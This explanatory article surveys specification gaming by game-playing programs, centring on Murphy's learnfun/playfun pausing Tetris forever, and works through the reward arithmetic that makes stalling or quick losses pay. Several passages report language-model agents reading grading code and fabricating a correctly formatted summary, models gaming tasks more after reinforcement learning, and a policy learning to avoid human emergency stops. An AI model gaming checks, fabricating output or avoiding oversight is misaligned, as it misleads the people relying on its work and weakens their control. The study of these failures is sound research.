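# Game-playing agents that exploit the engine or stall to avoid losing

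## How a program plays a game, and what counts as gaming it

In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, the programmer Tom Murphy (2013) described a program for playing Nintendo games. In Tetris, it stacked the blocks badly until the next piece would have ended the game, then pressed pause and never resumed.

The case is a well-known example of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective its designers gave it without achieving what they intended. Game-playing programs have provided examples for decades. Some stall, some use faults in a game's code to collect points, and a few have crashed matches that they might otherwise have lost. How this happens depends on how a program plays a game.

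### States, actions and endings

A video game runs as a loop. At any moment the game has a state, which is everything in its memory, such as the position of each character, the score and the number of lives. The player supplies an action. The game engine, the code that holds the state, uses that action to compute the next state, and the loop repeats.

The loop runs 60 times a second on the Nintendo Entertainment System, the console Murphy used. The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory. Its controller has eight buttons, so a program can send any of 2⁸ = 256 button combinations each time the loop runs. One button is Start, which pauses many games. A pause is an input like any other in the loop, and the console keeps running and reading the controller while the blocks stay still.

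Researchers use an emulator, software that imitates the console, and rarely the console itself. An emulator lets a program do two things that no human player can. Emulation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs from the same starting point always produce the same game, so the program can replay a good run exactly. The program can also save the complete state of the game, try something, and then restore the saved state, which Murphy calls time travel.

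*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gives researchers a common interface to an emulator of another old console, the Atari 2600. The software reads each game's score, detects when the game has ended, and runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed.

An episode is one play of a game, from the reset to game over. It finishes in a terminal state, where no further action has any effect. Some games may never reach one. In the Atari game Tennis, a player can keep the match going forever by refusing to serve, so Bellemare and colleagues added an option to cut off an episode after a fixed number of frames. In their own experiments, the limit was 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play. Without such a limit, an agent can avoid a loss at the end of the game either by winning or by never reaching the end.

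### What drives each kind of player

The documented cases involve four kinds of program: planning searches, evolved players, reinforcement learners and language-model agents. Each has an objective, the number or comparison its makers built or selected it to do well on, but the objective affects behaviour differently in each kind.

A planning search chooses moves by trying them out in the emulator. From the current state, it runs many sequences of inputs, scores the position each one leads to, then restores the saved state and plays the start of the best sequence. It needs a copy of the game and a way to score positions, but no practice. It is limited by its search horizon, the number of steps it can look ahead. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so searching every sequence one second ahead would take 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, simulated steps. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that their exhaustive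 search could look ahead about a third of a second, which is enough to collect nearby points and avoid an immediate death but little more.

A search that spends its effort on the more promising branches goes much deeper. In the game Asterix, one such search averaged 290,700 points, against 987 for the best program that had to learn from experience. Even so, the search ignores any loss beyond its horizon when it scores possible moves. Murphy's Tetris player is also a planning search. A companion program worked out its objective from a short recording of Murphy playing.

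To evolve a game-playing program, the experimenter starts with a population of varied programs, has each one play, and ranks them by a fitness function, an automatic measure of how well each one did. The experimenter then copies the best ones with small random changes and repeats the cycle for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walking robot. If fitness is the distance covered before a fall, the controllers that travel farthest have the most offspring. No program in the population has to represent the goal or plan for it. Selection spreads any trait that raises the measured fitness, whether the trait is a skill or just benefits from a quirk of the scoring.

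A reinforcement learner has no copy of the game to search. It acts, receives a reward (on Atari, usually the change in the score), and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state, towards actions that led to more reward. The quantity it learns to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward one step after time t. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The sum stops at the terminal state. A policy can therefore raise its return by prolonging an episode that keeps giving positive rewards, or by delaying an ending that carries a negative one.

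Sometimes the easiest way for an agent to protect its return is not to play, because it then loses no points. Bellemare and colleagues trained learners on 55 Atari games, for 5,000 episodes at a time, and compared them with trivial policies such as pressing the same button throughout. Doing nothing gave the best result in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis.

A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that acts through tools, such as a command line. It issues a command, reads the result, and then issues another. Written instructions set its objective, such as winning a game of chess. Rewards usually don't change the model while it plays, so its behavior depends on those instructions and on tendencies from earlier training, which for recent models includes a good deal of reinforcement learning.

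Such an agent can also take far more actions than a joystick allows. With a command line, it may be able to open the game's files or the code that grades the result. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a clerical task in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. The model read the grading code, which checked only the format of the answers, and then made up a correctly formatted summary of the missing article.

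### Drawing the boundary

In April 2018, the researcher Victoria Krakovna began a public list of cases, *Specification Gaming Examples*. She included only clear hacks, not solutions that were merely poor. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explained the idea at more length in *Specification gaming*, written for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Their definition requires both that the system satisfy the objective and that its designers wanted something else. The first condition rules out plain incompetence, such as a program that loses at Tetris because it stacks blocks badly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues apply much the same test to language models, asking whether an action scores highly on the evaluation and whether the model's developers or users intended it. Many authors call this reward hacking, though some use that term only for exploits that arise during reinforcement learning.

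Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure, but it falls outside the definition because the objective is sound. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system can learn a different goal even when its designers rewarded the right thing. In new situations, pursuing that goal leads the system to act in ways they didn't intend.

Exploiting a bug less clearly counts as gaming the specification, because the reward may be exactly what the designer intended even if the game's code contains an error. Krakovna and colleagues include such cases by defining "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment as well as the reward. In their example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had assumed, probably without thinking about it, that the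 simulated physics would not permit this. Krakovna and colleagues treat that false assumption as part of the task specification.

Among game-playing programs, four behaviours recur:

- An engine exploit uses a fault in the game's code or emulator that its makers did not intend. In one case that Lehman and colleagues relate, robots evolved for the video game NERO climbed vertical walls with a special wiggle.
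- Stalling means acting so that the game does not move towards its end, for instance by pausing it or by passing every turn.
- A scoring loop is a cycle of actions that earns points repeatedly without progress through the game, as when a racing boat circles past the same targets and never finishes the course.
- Crashing the match means causing the game or an opponent's program to fail, so that no loss goes on record.

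An agent can combine these behaviours by using an engine bug to create a scoring loop. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists an agent that used a bug in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to stay in a treasure room and collect points without limit. Stalling does not require a bug. When an agent paused Tetris to avoid losing, the pause button worked as designed.

### The flipped block and move 37

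It is usually easy to check whether a behaviour satisfied the objective, but harder to determine what the designers intended. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two surprising examples.

One example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to grasp one block and stack it on another. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the task was to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and the agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of lifting and placing the block, which was difficult, the agent flipped it upside down, raising the bottom face at once. Popov and colleagues went on to report policies that grasp and stack blocks robustly.

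The other surprise is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished expert players and was pivotal to AlphaGo winning the game.

In both cases, an optimiser found a route its makers had not foreseen, but the objectives differed. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, so an unexpected way of winning was welcome, whereas a raised bottom face was only a stand-in for a stacked block. Krakovna and colleagues place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. They also say that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate trick that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the objective can matter more as algorithms improve.

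Whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure also depends on the experiment's purpose. If researchers use Atari games only to test whether a learning algorithm can raise a score, Krakovna and colleagues consider finding a loophole a good sign, because the algorithm did what it was meant to do. Murphy took that view of his own program and listed bug exploitation among its merits. The same behaviour would be a failure if the aim were an agent that plays the way people do.

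It is also not always clear what a game's makers intended. Another entry on Montezuma's Revenge in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent that made a key reappear through a flaw in the emulator, but adds that this may be a deliberate feature of the game. If so, the agent found a good move. Stalling can also be legitimate. A chess player who draws a lost position by perpetual check has used the rules well, and nobody calls it cheating. The Tetris pause seems different mainly because the person who ran the program wanted it to play Tetris.

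### What a list of cases can establish

Krakovna's list had 30 entries when it opened and around 60 by April 2020. Anyone could submit a case through an online form. Many of the sources are research papers, but one is a comment on the forum Hacker News, and another is a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. Each entry summarizes its source in a sentence or two, so the original is a better reference for details.

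Lehman and colleagues selected their examples just as deliberately, but their material was better sourced because the researchers who ran the experiments supplied the accounts. Lehman's team put out a call on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for a "greatest hits" collection. Some are exploits, and others are solutions that the experimenters admired.

Both collections show convincingly that specification gaming happens, but they cannot show how often, because people submit cases that surprised them and leave out ordinary runs in which a program played Tetris poorly and lost. Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes all come from digital evolution, while Krakovna's list also includes planning searches and reinforcement learners. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to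 select for and what they actually selected for. Their judgement draws on long experience, but it concerns the share of surprises, not the share of experiments.

Measuring how often models game tasks requires a fixed set of tasks and a count of every run, including the uneventful ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured this rate for language models in eight settings, including data entry, sales, customer service and programming problems with one faulty test. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least often.

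They also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. None of the eight settings is a video game, and the researchers built an opening for gaming into each one. The figures therefore measure how often a model takes such an opening, but don't show how many ordinary tasks contain one.

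## How a Nintendo-playing program came to pause Tetris

Two programs, which Murphy named learnfun and playfun, produced the Tetris pause. Learnfun derives an objective from a short recording of Murphy playing the game, and playfun plans ahead to choose which buttons to press. Murphy wanted a method with no built-in knowledge of any particular game. He tuned the programs on Super Mario Bros., then ran them with the same settings on other games, including Tetris.

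The paper came out on April Fools' Day in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* (2013), from a humorous conference at Carnegie Mellon University. Despite the jokes, the system is real, and Murphy released its source code and videos of its play. In the summary of a later talk, *Learnfun and Playfun*, Murphy reported that it worked on dozens of games without modification, with results ranging from impressive to "hilariously bad".

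### How learnfun measures progress

Learnfun uses only the contents of the console's memory at each frame and the buttons the player pressed, not the picture or the sound. Murphy assumed that winning always means some value in memory going up, such as the score, the level number or the character's position. This assumption fails in some games, such as The Karate Kid, where the player has to bring the opponent's health down, which learnfun cannot track.

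Even when progress does mean going up, one byte may not capture it. Super Mario Bros. stores the current world in one byte and the level within that world in another. After World 1-4 comes World 2-1, so a player who finishes the first world passes through these pairs:

(1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4), (2, 1)

The level number drops from 4 to 1 at the last step. The world number never drops, but it stays the same for the first four levels. The solution is to compare pairs the way a dictionary orders words, with the second number mattering only if the first numbers are equal:

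(w₁, ℓ₁) < (w₂, ℓ₂) if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and ℓ₁ < ℓ₂

By this rule, (1, 4) comes before (2, 1), and the pair rises at every step. This lexicographic ordering can have more than two parts, and it also handles numbers too large for one byte, as scores often are.

Learnfun has no information about which bytes hold the world and the level. It builds each ordering one byte at a time, starting from an empty list, under which all moments in the recording tie. A byte qualifies for the list if its value never falls, and rises at least once, between consecutive moments that still tie. Learnfun picks a qualifying byte arbitrarily, adds it to the end of the list and repeats until no byte qualifies.

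In the example, learnfun can add the world number to the list immediately, but not the level number, which falls in the step from (1, 4) to (2, 1). Once the world number is on the list, that step already counts as an increase, so only the other three steps matter. The level number rises in all three, so learnfun can then add it.

Good play often breaks such orderings briefly, for instance when Mario backs up to get around an obstacle, so Learnfun generates many orderings. It makes 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and others from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart.

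Learnfun then gives each ordering a weight. It lists the distinct values that the ordering took during the recording, from lowest to highest, and measures how far up the list the recording began and ended. The weight is the end position minus the start position, or zero if the result is negative. The five pairs above run from 0/5 to 4/5, so the weight is 0.8.

Murphy describes an ideal ordering as one that starts at its lowest value, ends at its highest and rises steadily in between. A clock does this, and games keep similar internal values, such as counters of the frames that have passed and a cursor that marks the current place in the music. A counter that rose on every frame of a 4,000-frame recording would get a weight of 3,999/4,000, almost the maximum. Murphy's graph of the objectives learned for Tetris appears to include some frame counters, which climb smoothly from the beginning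 of the recording to the end.

In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a thread on a forum for people who use emulators to make record-speed playthroughs, Patashu pointed out that such counters rise however well or badly the program plays. Patashu suggested giving less weight to values that always go up, but added that a counter might stop while the character is dying, in which case it would be informative.

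### How playfun chooses its buttons

Learnfun also cuts the recorded button presses into ten-frame chunks, each a sixth of a second long. Murphy calls these motifs and weights them by how often they occur. Playfun searches over motifs because single frames are too short. When Murphy had it try every button combination at each frame and keep the best, Mario at most twitched in place, since one frame of input rarely affects progress by the next frame.

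The search could also pause the game because the motifs included Start, the pause button. Bubble Bobble, for example, takes two presses of Start to begin. Learnfun skips the recording before the first press, but the second ends up among the motifs. Tetris has several menu screens to get through. Playfun has no separate set of buttons for menus, so it can press Start at any point in the game.

To plan, playfun keeps 40 candidate input sequences, which Murphy calls futures. Each is between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly one to thirteen seconds. At the start they are mostly random strings of motifs. Playfun then repeats the following round:

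1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move, and adds random motifs if it has fewer than 40 different moves.
2. It tries each move in the emulator, follows it with each of the 40 futures in turn, and compares the memory at the end with the memory at the start. With 40 moves, that makes 1,600 trial runs.
3. It gives each move a total based only on the futures in which the objectives went up, and commits to the move with the highest total.
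4. It scores the futures as well, this time counting losses. It discards the five worst, replaces seven others with altered copies of the best, and extends any that have become too short.

Playfun leaves losses out of each move's total because it can abandon a bad future later. An earlier version judged positions partly by their worst outcome, which made Mario hesitate in front of medium-sized pits. Under the later rule, a future in which the character dies leaves the move's total unchanged.

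The method is slow. On a high-end desktop computer, an hour of searching produced about 1,000 frames, or 16 seconds of play. Every so often, playfun goes back over a recent stretch of the game and looks for a better way to play it.

### Why a paused game scored well

Playfun took several seconds to start Tetris because it kept entering the menu and going back to the title screen. It then placed the pieces worse than random and completed no lines. Murphy suspected that this was because every placed piece earns a few points, which rewards dropping pieces quickly over fitting them together. A commenter in the 2013 MetaFilter discussion *A general technique for automating NES games* added that the reward for completing a line came too late for the search to reach it.

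As the screen filled up, the play became slightly more like real Tetris. Murphy thought some of the futures playfun simulated probably now reached the end of the game. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun pressed Start and paused it.

In his account of Bubble Bobble, Murphy guesses that the program pauses because paused states "probably look like modest progress", with bytes such as the music cursor still advancing. The same reasoning would explain the pause in Tetris if some of the counters in its objective also ran while the game was paused.

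A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the choice could flip. Suppose a future's score is the weight of the orderings that rose minus the weight of those that fell, a rule Murphy uses when playfun revises earlier moves. Suppose also that the orderings that track clocks have a total weight of 2 and those that track the game itself have a total of 5.

| What happens in the future | Clock orderings | Game orderings | Score | Counts towards the move |
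|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player places pieces safely | +2 | +5 | +7 | 7 |
| The game stays paused | +2 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| The game ends and its values reset | +2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |

While there is room on the screen, most futures place pieces safely, so playing on scores much higher than pausing. If 30 of the 40 futures survive, playing on is worth 210, while a pause in which all 40 futures stay paused is worth 80. When the stack is about to reach the top, perhaps three futures survive, and playing on is worth only 21. Pausing is still worth 80, so it now scores higher.

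The game stays paused for the same reason. The blocks do not move during the pause, so when playfun compares the moves again ten frames later, resuming still almost always leads to game over. Playfun never stops on its own, so the pause could continue until Murphy shut the program down.

Murphy's other observations fit this account. During development, playfun sometimes filled all its futures with waiting because the motif for pressing no buttons had gained too much weight. He traced this to frame counters and the music cursor, which make waiting count as a small improvement in many games. He then capped motif weights and kept some futures completely random. He also noticed that when playfun revised its earlier moves, a shorter sequence scored worse than an otherwise equal longer one if the objective included such a counter.

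The evidence that the clock bytes caused the pause is indirect. Murphy describes one Tetris run and does not report repeating it with those bytes removed from the objective. If the pause had disappeared without them, that would have been good evidence that they were responsible.

In the forum thread *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]*, one reader described the ending as something nobody expected "when we wrote that utility function". However, Learnfun had inferred the function from a recording of Murphy's play instead of using one written by hand, and nothing in the recording distinguished making progress in Tetris from letting time pass.

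Another reader in that thread argued that the program would still have paused if it had searched deeply enough to complete lines. That seems right for any position that is already lost. A deeper search might have kept the stack low for much longer, but the program would have faced the same choice once every continuation led to game over.

### The pause that ended

In Bubble Bobble, a dinosaur named Bub traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. Playfun paused this game too. On Bub's last life, with monsters closing in, it stayed paused for about 1,000 frames, or about 17 seconds of game time, then unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession.

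The monsters stand still during a pause, but the search continues. Playfun chooses ten frames at a time, so 1,000 frames gave it about 100 rounds of searching. In each round it replaced up to twelve futures with new or altered ones, for a total of up to about 1,200. Each round also used up the first ten frames of the futures it kept, so a jump that would have come too late moved earlier during the pause. Murphy describes the program as burning through futures until a good one randomly turned up.

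A reader in *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]* explained that Tetris went differently because the program was trapped. Bub still had a way out, and more searching could find it. In Tetris, the next piece would end the game, and more searching could not make room for it. The same preference for pausing that gave the program useful time to plan in Bub's game therefore led to a permanent stall in Tetris.

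The pauses became a nuisance even in Bubble Bobble. The program reached level 5, while Murphy's own recording stopped at the beginning of level 4. Murphy ended the run there, partly because it was "getting pretty pausey" and partly because he wanted to try other games before the conference deadline.

He saw the Start button as an unsolved problem. He wrote that when it is among the motifs, it often shows up during play in annoying ways, but he did not feel good about blacklisting it because it seemed to do something useful in Bubble Bobble. He suggested letting playfun skip a turn instead, so that it could look for better futures without sending any input to the game.

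Skipping turns could replace the useful pause in Bubble Bobble, but it would not save a lost game of Tetris, because no better future is available. Banning Start completely would have prevented both pauses, but it would also have left playfun stuck at the title screen of any game that needs Start to begin, unless a person got it through the menus first.

### Why the program often let itself die

Murphy's Tetris result came from the first time he ran the program on that game, as did his results for every other game except Super Mario Bros. Learnfun had fixed the objective before play began, and playfun started with no experience from earlier games. When playfun reached game over in trial runs, it restored the saved state and carried on. The usual story, that an AI learned to pause Tetris when it was about to lose, wrongly suggests that the program lost many times before it discovered a way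 out.

Playfun adjusts itself a little within a game, raising the weight of motifs that seem to have led to progress and lowering the weight of those that seem to have set it back. This could have made pressing Start more common during the Tetris run, but Murphy does not say whether it did.

The program also did not seem to be trying to stay alive, since it wasted Bub's first lives in Bubble Bobble. Murphy thought it did this because dying looked like a fast way to get back to the corner where Bub reappears. He saw the same behavior in other games that bring the character back quickly.

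The clearest case came in Super Mario Bros. Murphy had spent about six weekends trying to get the program through World 1-2. When it finally finished the level cleanly, Mario immediately jumped into the first pit of World 1-3, an easy one. Murphy believed this was the best future available. Dying set Mario back by only one screen, the objective did not include the number of lives, and the other futures probably made little progress.

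Learnfun includes a byte in its orderings only if the byte rises at least once in the recording. If the player never gains an extra life, the byte that counts lives never rises, so learnfun leaves it out. Losing a life then matters only through its effect on other bytes, such as Mario's position. That effect comes late, because the game's memory changes little until Mario reappears at a checkpoint. A death therefore counts for little in a future that ends before then.

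This may also be why the program played more carefully on its last life. Losing an earlier life usually sets the player back somewhat, but losing the last one can restart the game and reset the score and level, which the objective does track. Murphy does not offer this explanation, but it doesn't assume that the program cared about survival.

In a later video, Murphy showed the same pattern in the space shooter Gradius. Scimeca reported in the Daily Dot article *‘Playfun’ is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games* that the program let its ship die whenever bullets trapped it, until it had one life left, and then played much better. Scimeca wrote that by then it apparently "understands what's at stake". A bigger drop in the objective from losing the last life would be enough to produce the change.

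The program did not always protect its last life. In Adventure Island, it lost by jumping into a vibrating skull surrounded by fireballs. In Pac-Man, it ran into ghosts on the first level with 13 dots left, after wandering so far from the remaining dots that none of its futures reached them. Murphy mentions no pause in either game, though he does not say whether Start was among the motifs. The program paused when Start was available and the other options scored worse, but in many situations dying scored better than pausing.

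### Two bugs in Super Mario Bros.

The search that found the pause also found faults in the games. In one scene, Mario bounces off a Goomba, a small walking enemy, and rises towards the feet of a second one above him. He is rising too slowly to reach the platform he is heading for, and touching an enemy from below would normally kill him. But he reaches the top of his jump just before the collision, so he is falling when they touch. The game counts any contact while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him. The second Goomba dies, and the extra bounce carries Mario to the platform.

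Playfun could use this rule without any information about it by trying many sequences in the emulator. The ones with this exact timing ended with Mario alive and further along. A person would have to discover the bug and then hit the right moment, whereas playfun could test the timing in advance.

The post that opened *NES-game playing AI* described such tricks as bugs not commonly known to human players. In the speedrunning thread that Patashu started, however, a member called Noxxa recognised the move as the "reverse stomp" and listed it alongside another Mario trick, the wall jump.

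A different bug held the program back in World 1-2, where a ledge with four coins leads to a dead end and Mario has to drop down again to continue. Early versions of playfun collected the coins and then kept jumping against the wall until time ran out. Faults in the game let the screen scroll slightly while Mario was getting nowhere. According to Murphy, this scrolling, along with the frame counter and the music cursor, kept the objective rising enough that the program stayed there.

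Murphy built the backtracking step largely to solve this problem, but it did not help. He eventually solved it by correcting an error in learnfun's weights, which had given credit to orderings that were already high at the start of the recording. After the fix, Mario still jumped up for the coins, but he came back down almost immediately and finished the level.

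## When delaying a loss is the best available move

Playfun's objective contained so many clocks that this is probably why it made a paused game look like progress. A much simpler objective that counts only wins and losses can also favour stalling.

### When stalling beats playing on

Suppose a win is worth w, a loss costs l, and an agent that plays on wins with probability p. The result arrives after k steps, so its value shrinks by a factor of γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. On average, playing on is worth

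γᵏ(pw − (1 − p)l)

A game that never ends pays nothing, so stalling for ever is worth 0. Stalling is therefore better whenever the expression above is negative, which happens when

p < l / (w + l)

If a win adds as much reward as a loss subtracts, and a paused game scores zero, pausing forever is better than playing on whenever the chance of winning is below one half. An agent with a 40% chance of winning should then pause the game and never resume, even though it gives up a possible win.

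The factor γᵏ has dropped out, so neither the length of the game nor the discount affects this choice. Both matter when an agent can delay a loss but not avoid it. With γ = 0.99 and l = 1, a certain loss is worth −0.90 at ten steps away, −0.37 at 100 and −0.007 at 500, so every step of delay raises the return.

The threshold also depends on how the designer weighs wins and losses. If losing carries no penalty, any chance of winning is worth taking. If the penalty for losing is nine times the reward for winning, the agent needs a 90% chance of winning. If losing is penalized and winning earns no reward, the threshold rises to 100%, and only a certain win is as good as doing nothing. Similarly, *RLVP* (2026) reports that training with a penalty and no outcome reward drove task success to zero in every run.

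In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Staying parked takes the place of stalling, and a car that sets off either arrives or crashes halfway. They could work out these values for nine published reward functions, seven of which gave a drive that ended in a crash a higher value than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, setting off would score at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

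One argument for such lenient rewards is that a heavy crash penalty can stop a learner from driving at all. A beginner has a low p, so the inequality favours staying parked, where it gets none of the practice that would raise p. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but suggest starting from a better policy or raising the penalty gradually during training. In such cases, stalling is better than the agent's current play but worse than the play it could learn.

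### Charging for time

An obvious response is to charge the agent a small amount c for every step. Stalling for ever then costs

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

Delaying has the same cost as an immediate, certain loss when c = (1 − γ)l. With γ = 0.99 and l = 1, the break-even charge is 0.01.

A smaller charge discourages some stalling but not all of it. An agent that plays on also pays the charge until the game ends, so only the payments after that point make a difference. The condition for stalling becomes

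p < (l − c / (1 − γ)) / (w + l)

With w = l = 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.005 per step lowers the chance of winning below which the agent stalls from one half to one quarter, so an agent with a 20% chance of winning would still stall.

Too large a per-step penalty creates a different problem, because losing quickly reduces the total penalty. The table shows the choices for an agent with a 30% chance of winning a game that lasts another 100 steps, using the same w, l and γ.

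| Charge per step | Stall for ever | Play on | Lose at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −1 | Stall |
| 0.005 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −1 | Play on |
| 0.01 | −1 | −0.78 | −1 | Play on |
| 0.02 | −2 | −1.41 | −1 | Lose at once |

At a penalty of 0.02 per step, even an agent with an 80% chance of winning would do better to lose on purpose. The range of workable penalties is narrower in longer games. In an even game with 100 steps to go, losing at once becomes the best choice when the penalty exceeds about 0.016. With 500 steps to go, the limit is about 0.01007, barely above the penalty needed to prevent stalling.

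*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) describes agents trained in a small grid world with feedback from a language model. A step penalty was essential to prevent reward hacking, but when the feedback was used directly as the reward, many penalty sizes kept the agent from settling on a solution.

Some designers instead reward the agent for each step. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robot locomotion, includes a constant survival reward to discourage behavior that ends episodes early. This makes sense when staying upright is part of the task, but in a task that ends when the agent succeeds, it gives the agent a reason not to finish.

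Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in imitation learning. In the method they studied, a second network scores how closely each step resembles an expert's, and the learner's reward is based on that score. One common reward formula never gives a negative value. In their example, the expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. A learner that steps back once and repeats the first move earns about 1.06, even though the step back earns nothing, while the expert's direct route earns 0.77.

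Another common formula gives only negative rewards, so it favours ending the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias.

### The living reward in a grid world

A standard example of both tendencies comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four columns and three rows. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills one square in the middle row.

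Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. Moving into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Every square other than the exits carries the same living reward, without discounting, and changing that one number changes the best policy:

| Living reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
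| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take a longer, safer route to +1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk of slipping into −1 |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

In the square between the wall and the −1 exit, the fourth policy has the agent walk into the wall, which *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows is the best move there. The agent stays put 80% of the time and otherwise slips up or down, so it needs five tries on average to get away. At −0.02 a step, those tries reduce its reward by 0.1 in total. Moving up would be quicker but would carry a 10% chance of slipping into the −1 exit. Despite the delay, the agent still reaches the +1 exit in the end.

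Without discounting, a positive living reward makes the agent delay forever. Even 0.001 per step adds up to more than the +1 exit after 1,000 steps, and the total keeps growing. With discounting at γ = 0.99, an agent that could take the +1 exit immediately would gain by staying only if the living reward exceeded 0.01. This threshold is the earlier break-even charge with its sign reversed.

### Time limits as endings or interruptions

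Most experiments cut off long episodes, so a stall cannot last for ever. Its value depends on how the learning algorithm treats the cut-off. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two cases in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. A time limit can be part of the task, like the final whistle in a football match, so that nothing afterwards counts. Researchers can also interrupt a task that would otherwise continue, to give the agent more varied experience.

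Many learners estimate the value of each state, meaning the return they can expect from it. After a step, the learner moves its estimate for the previous state towards

r + γv(s′)

where r is the reward it just received and v(s′) is its current estimate for the new state. At a real ending, nothing follows, so the target is r alone. At an interruption, the learner should keep the second term, because the game could have gone on.

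If an agent receives a penalty c per step, treating the time limit as a real ending reduces the total penalty for stalling. With T steps left, stalling until the limit incurs a discounted penalty of c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is less than the c/(1 − γ) for stalling forever. To match an immediate loss of 1 when γ = 0.99, c would have to be 0.016 with 100 steps left, 0.055 with 20 left and 1 on the last step. An agent that can tell how much time remains might therefore play normally for most of the game and stall near the end. If the algorithm treats the limit as an interruption, a penalty of 0.01 per step is enough throughout. Without a per-step penalty, stalling is worth 0 under either treatment, so changing how the algorithm treats the limit does not remove the incentive to stall.

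Pardo and colleagues showed that an agent's behavior depends on how it treats a time limit. They used a grid world with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move subtracted 1 from the score, standing still was free, and the episode stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the limit as the real end of the game, and received the remaining time as an input, went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stood still. An agent that treated the limit as an interruption always headed for the more valuable goal. Standing still is the best policy when the game ends before the agent can reach a goal, but it is a poor one if the game continues.

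Similar differences appeared in experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Agents that could tell the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the limit, although they would have fallen over if the episode had continued. An agent that trained on 200-step episodes and treated the limit as an interruption could hop for at least a million steps. The standard agent, trained without discounting or any information about the time, learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive.

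The standard software interface *Gymnasium* (2024) separates "termination", a real ending, from "truncation", an interruption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

Treating an interruption as a real ending can distort behaviour even without a penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could press an emergency stop while a policy was in control. When the learning algorithm counted each stop as a real ending, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed, even with the added reward set to zero throughout. The researchers dealt with this by treating each stop as an interruption.

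A related problem arises when training language models, because a length limit can cut off an answer before it is complete. Researchers disagree about how to score these answers. *DAPO* (2025) reports that punishing them added noise, since the reasoning might have been sound, and that leaving them out made training more stable. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that giving them a negative signal made the model's answers more efficient without harming later training.

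Leaving cut-off answers out of training can produce something close to a stall. In one experiment in *EasyPPO* (2026), these answers affected neither the policy nor the value estimates. The proportion of unfinished answers approached 100%, and the reward for completed answers rose while the overall reward stayed low. Suppose a model completes ten answers and gets four right, for a score of 40%. If the six wrong answers ran past the limit instead, it would score 100% on completed answers without solving any more problems.

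### The horizon effect

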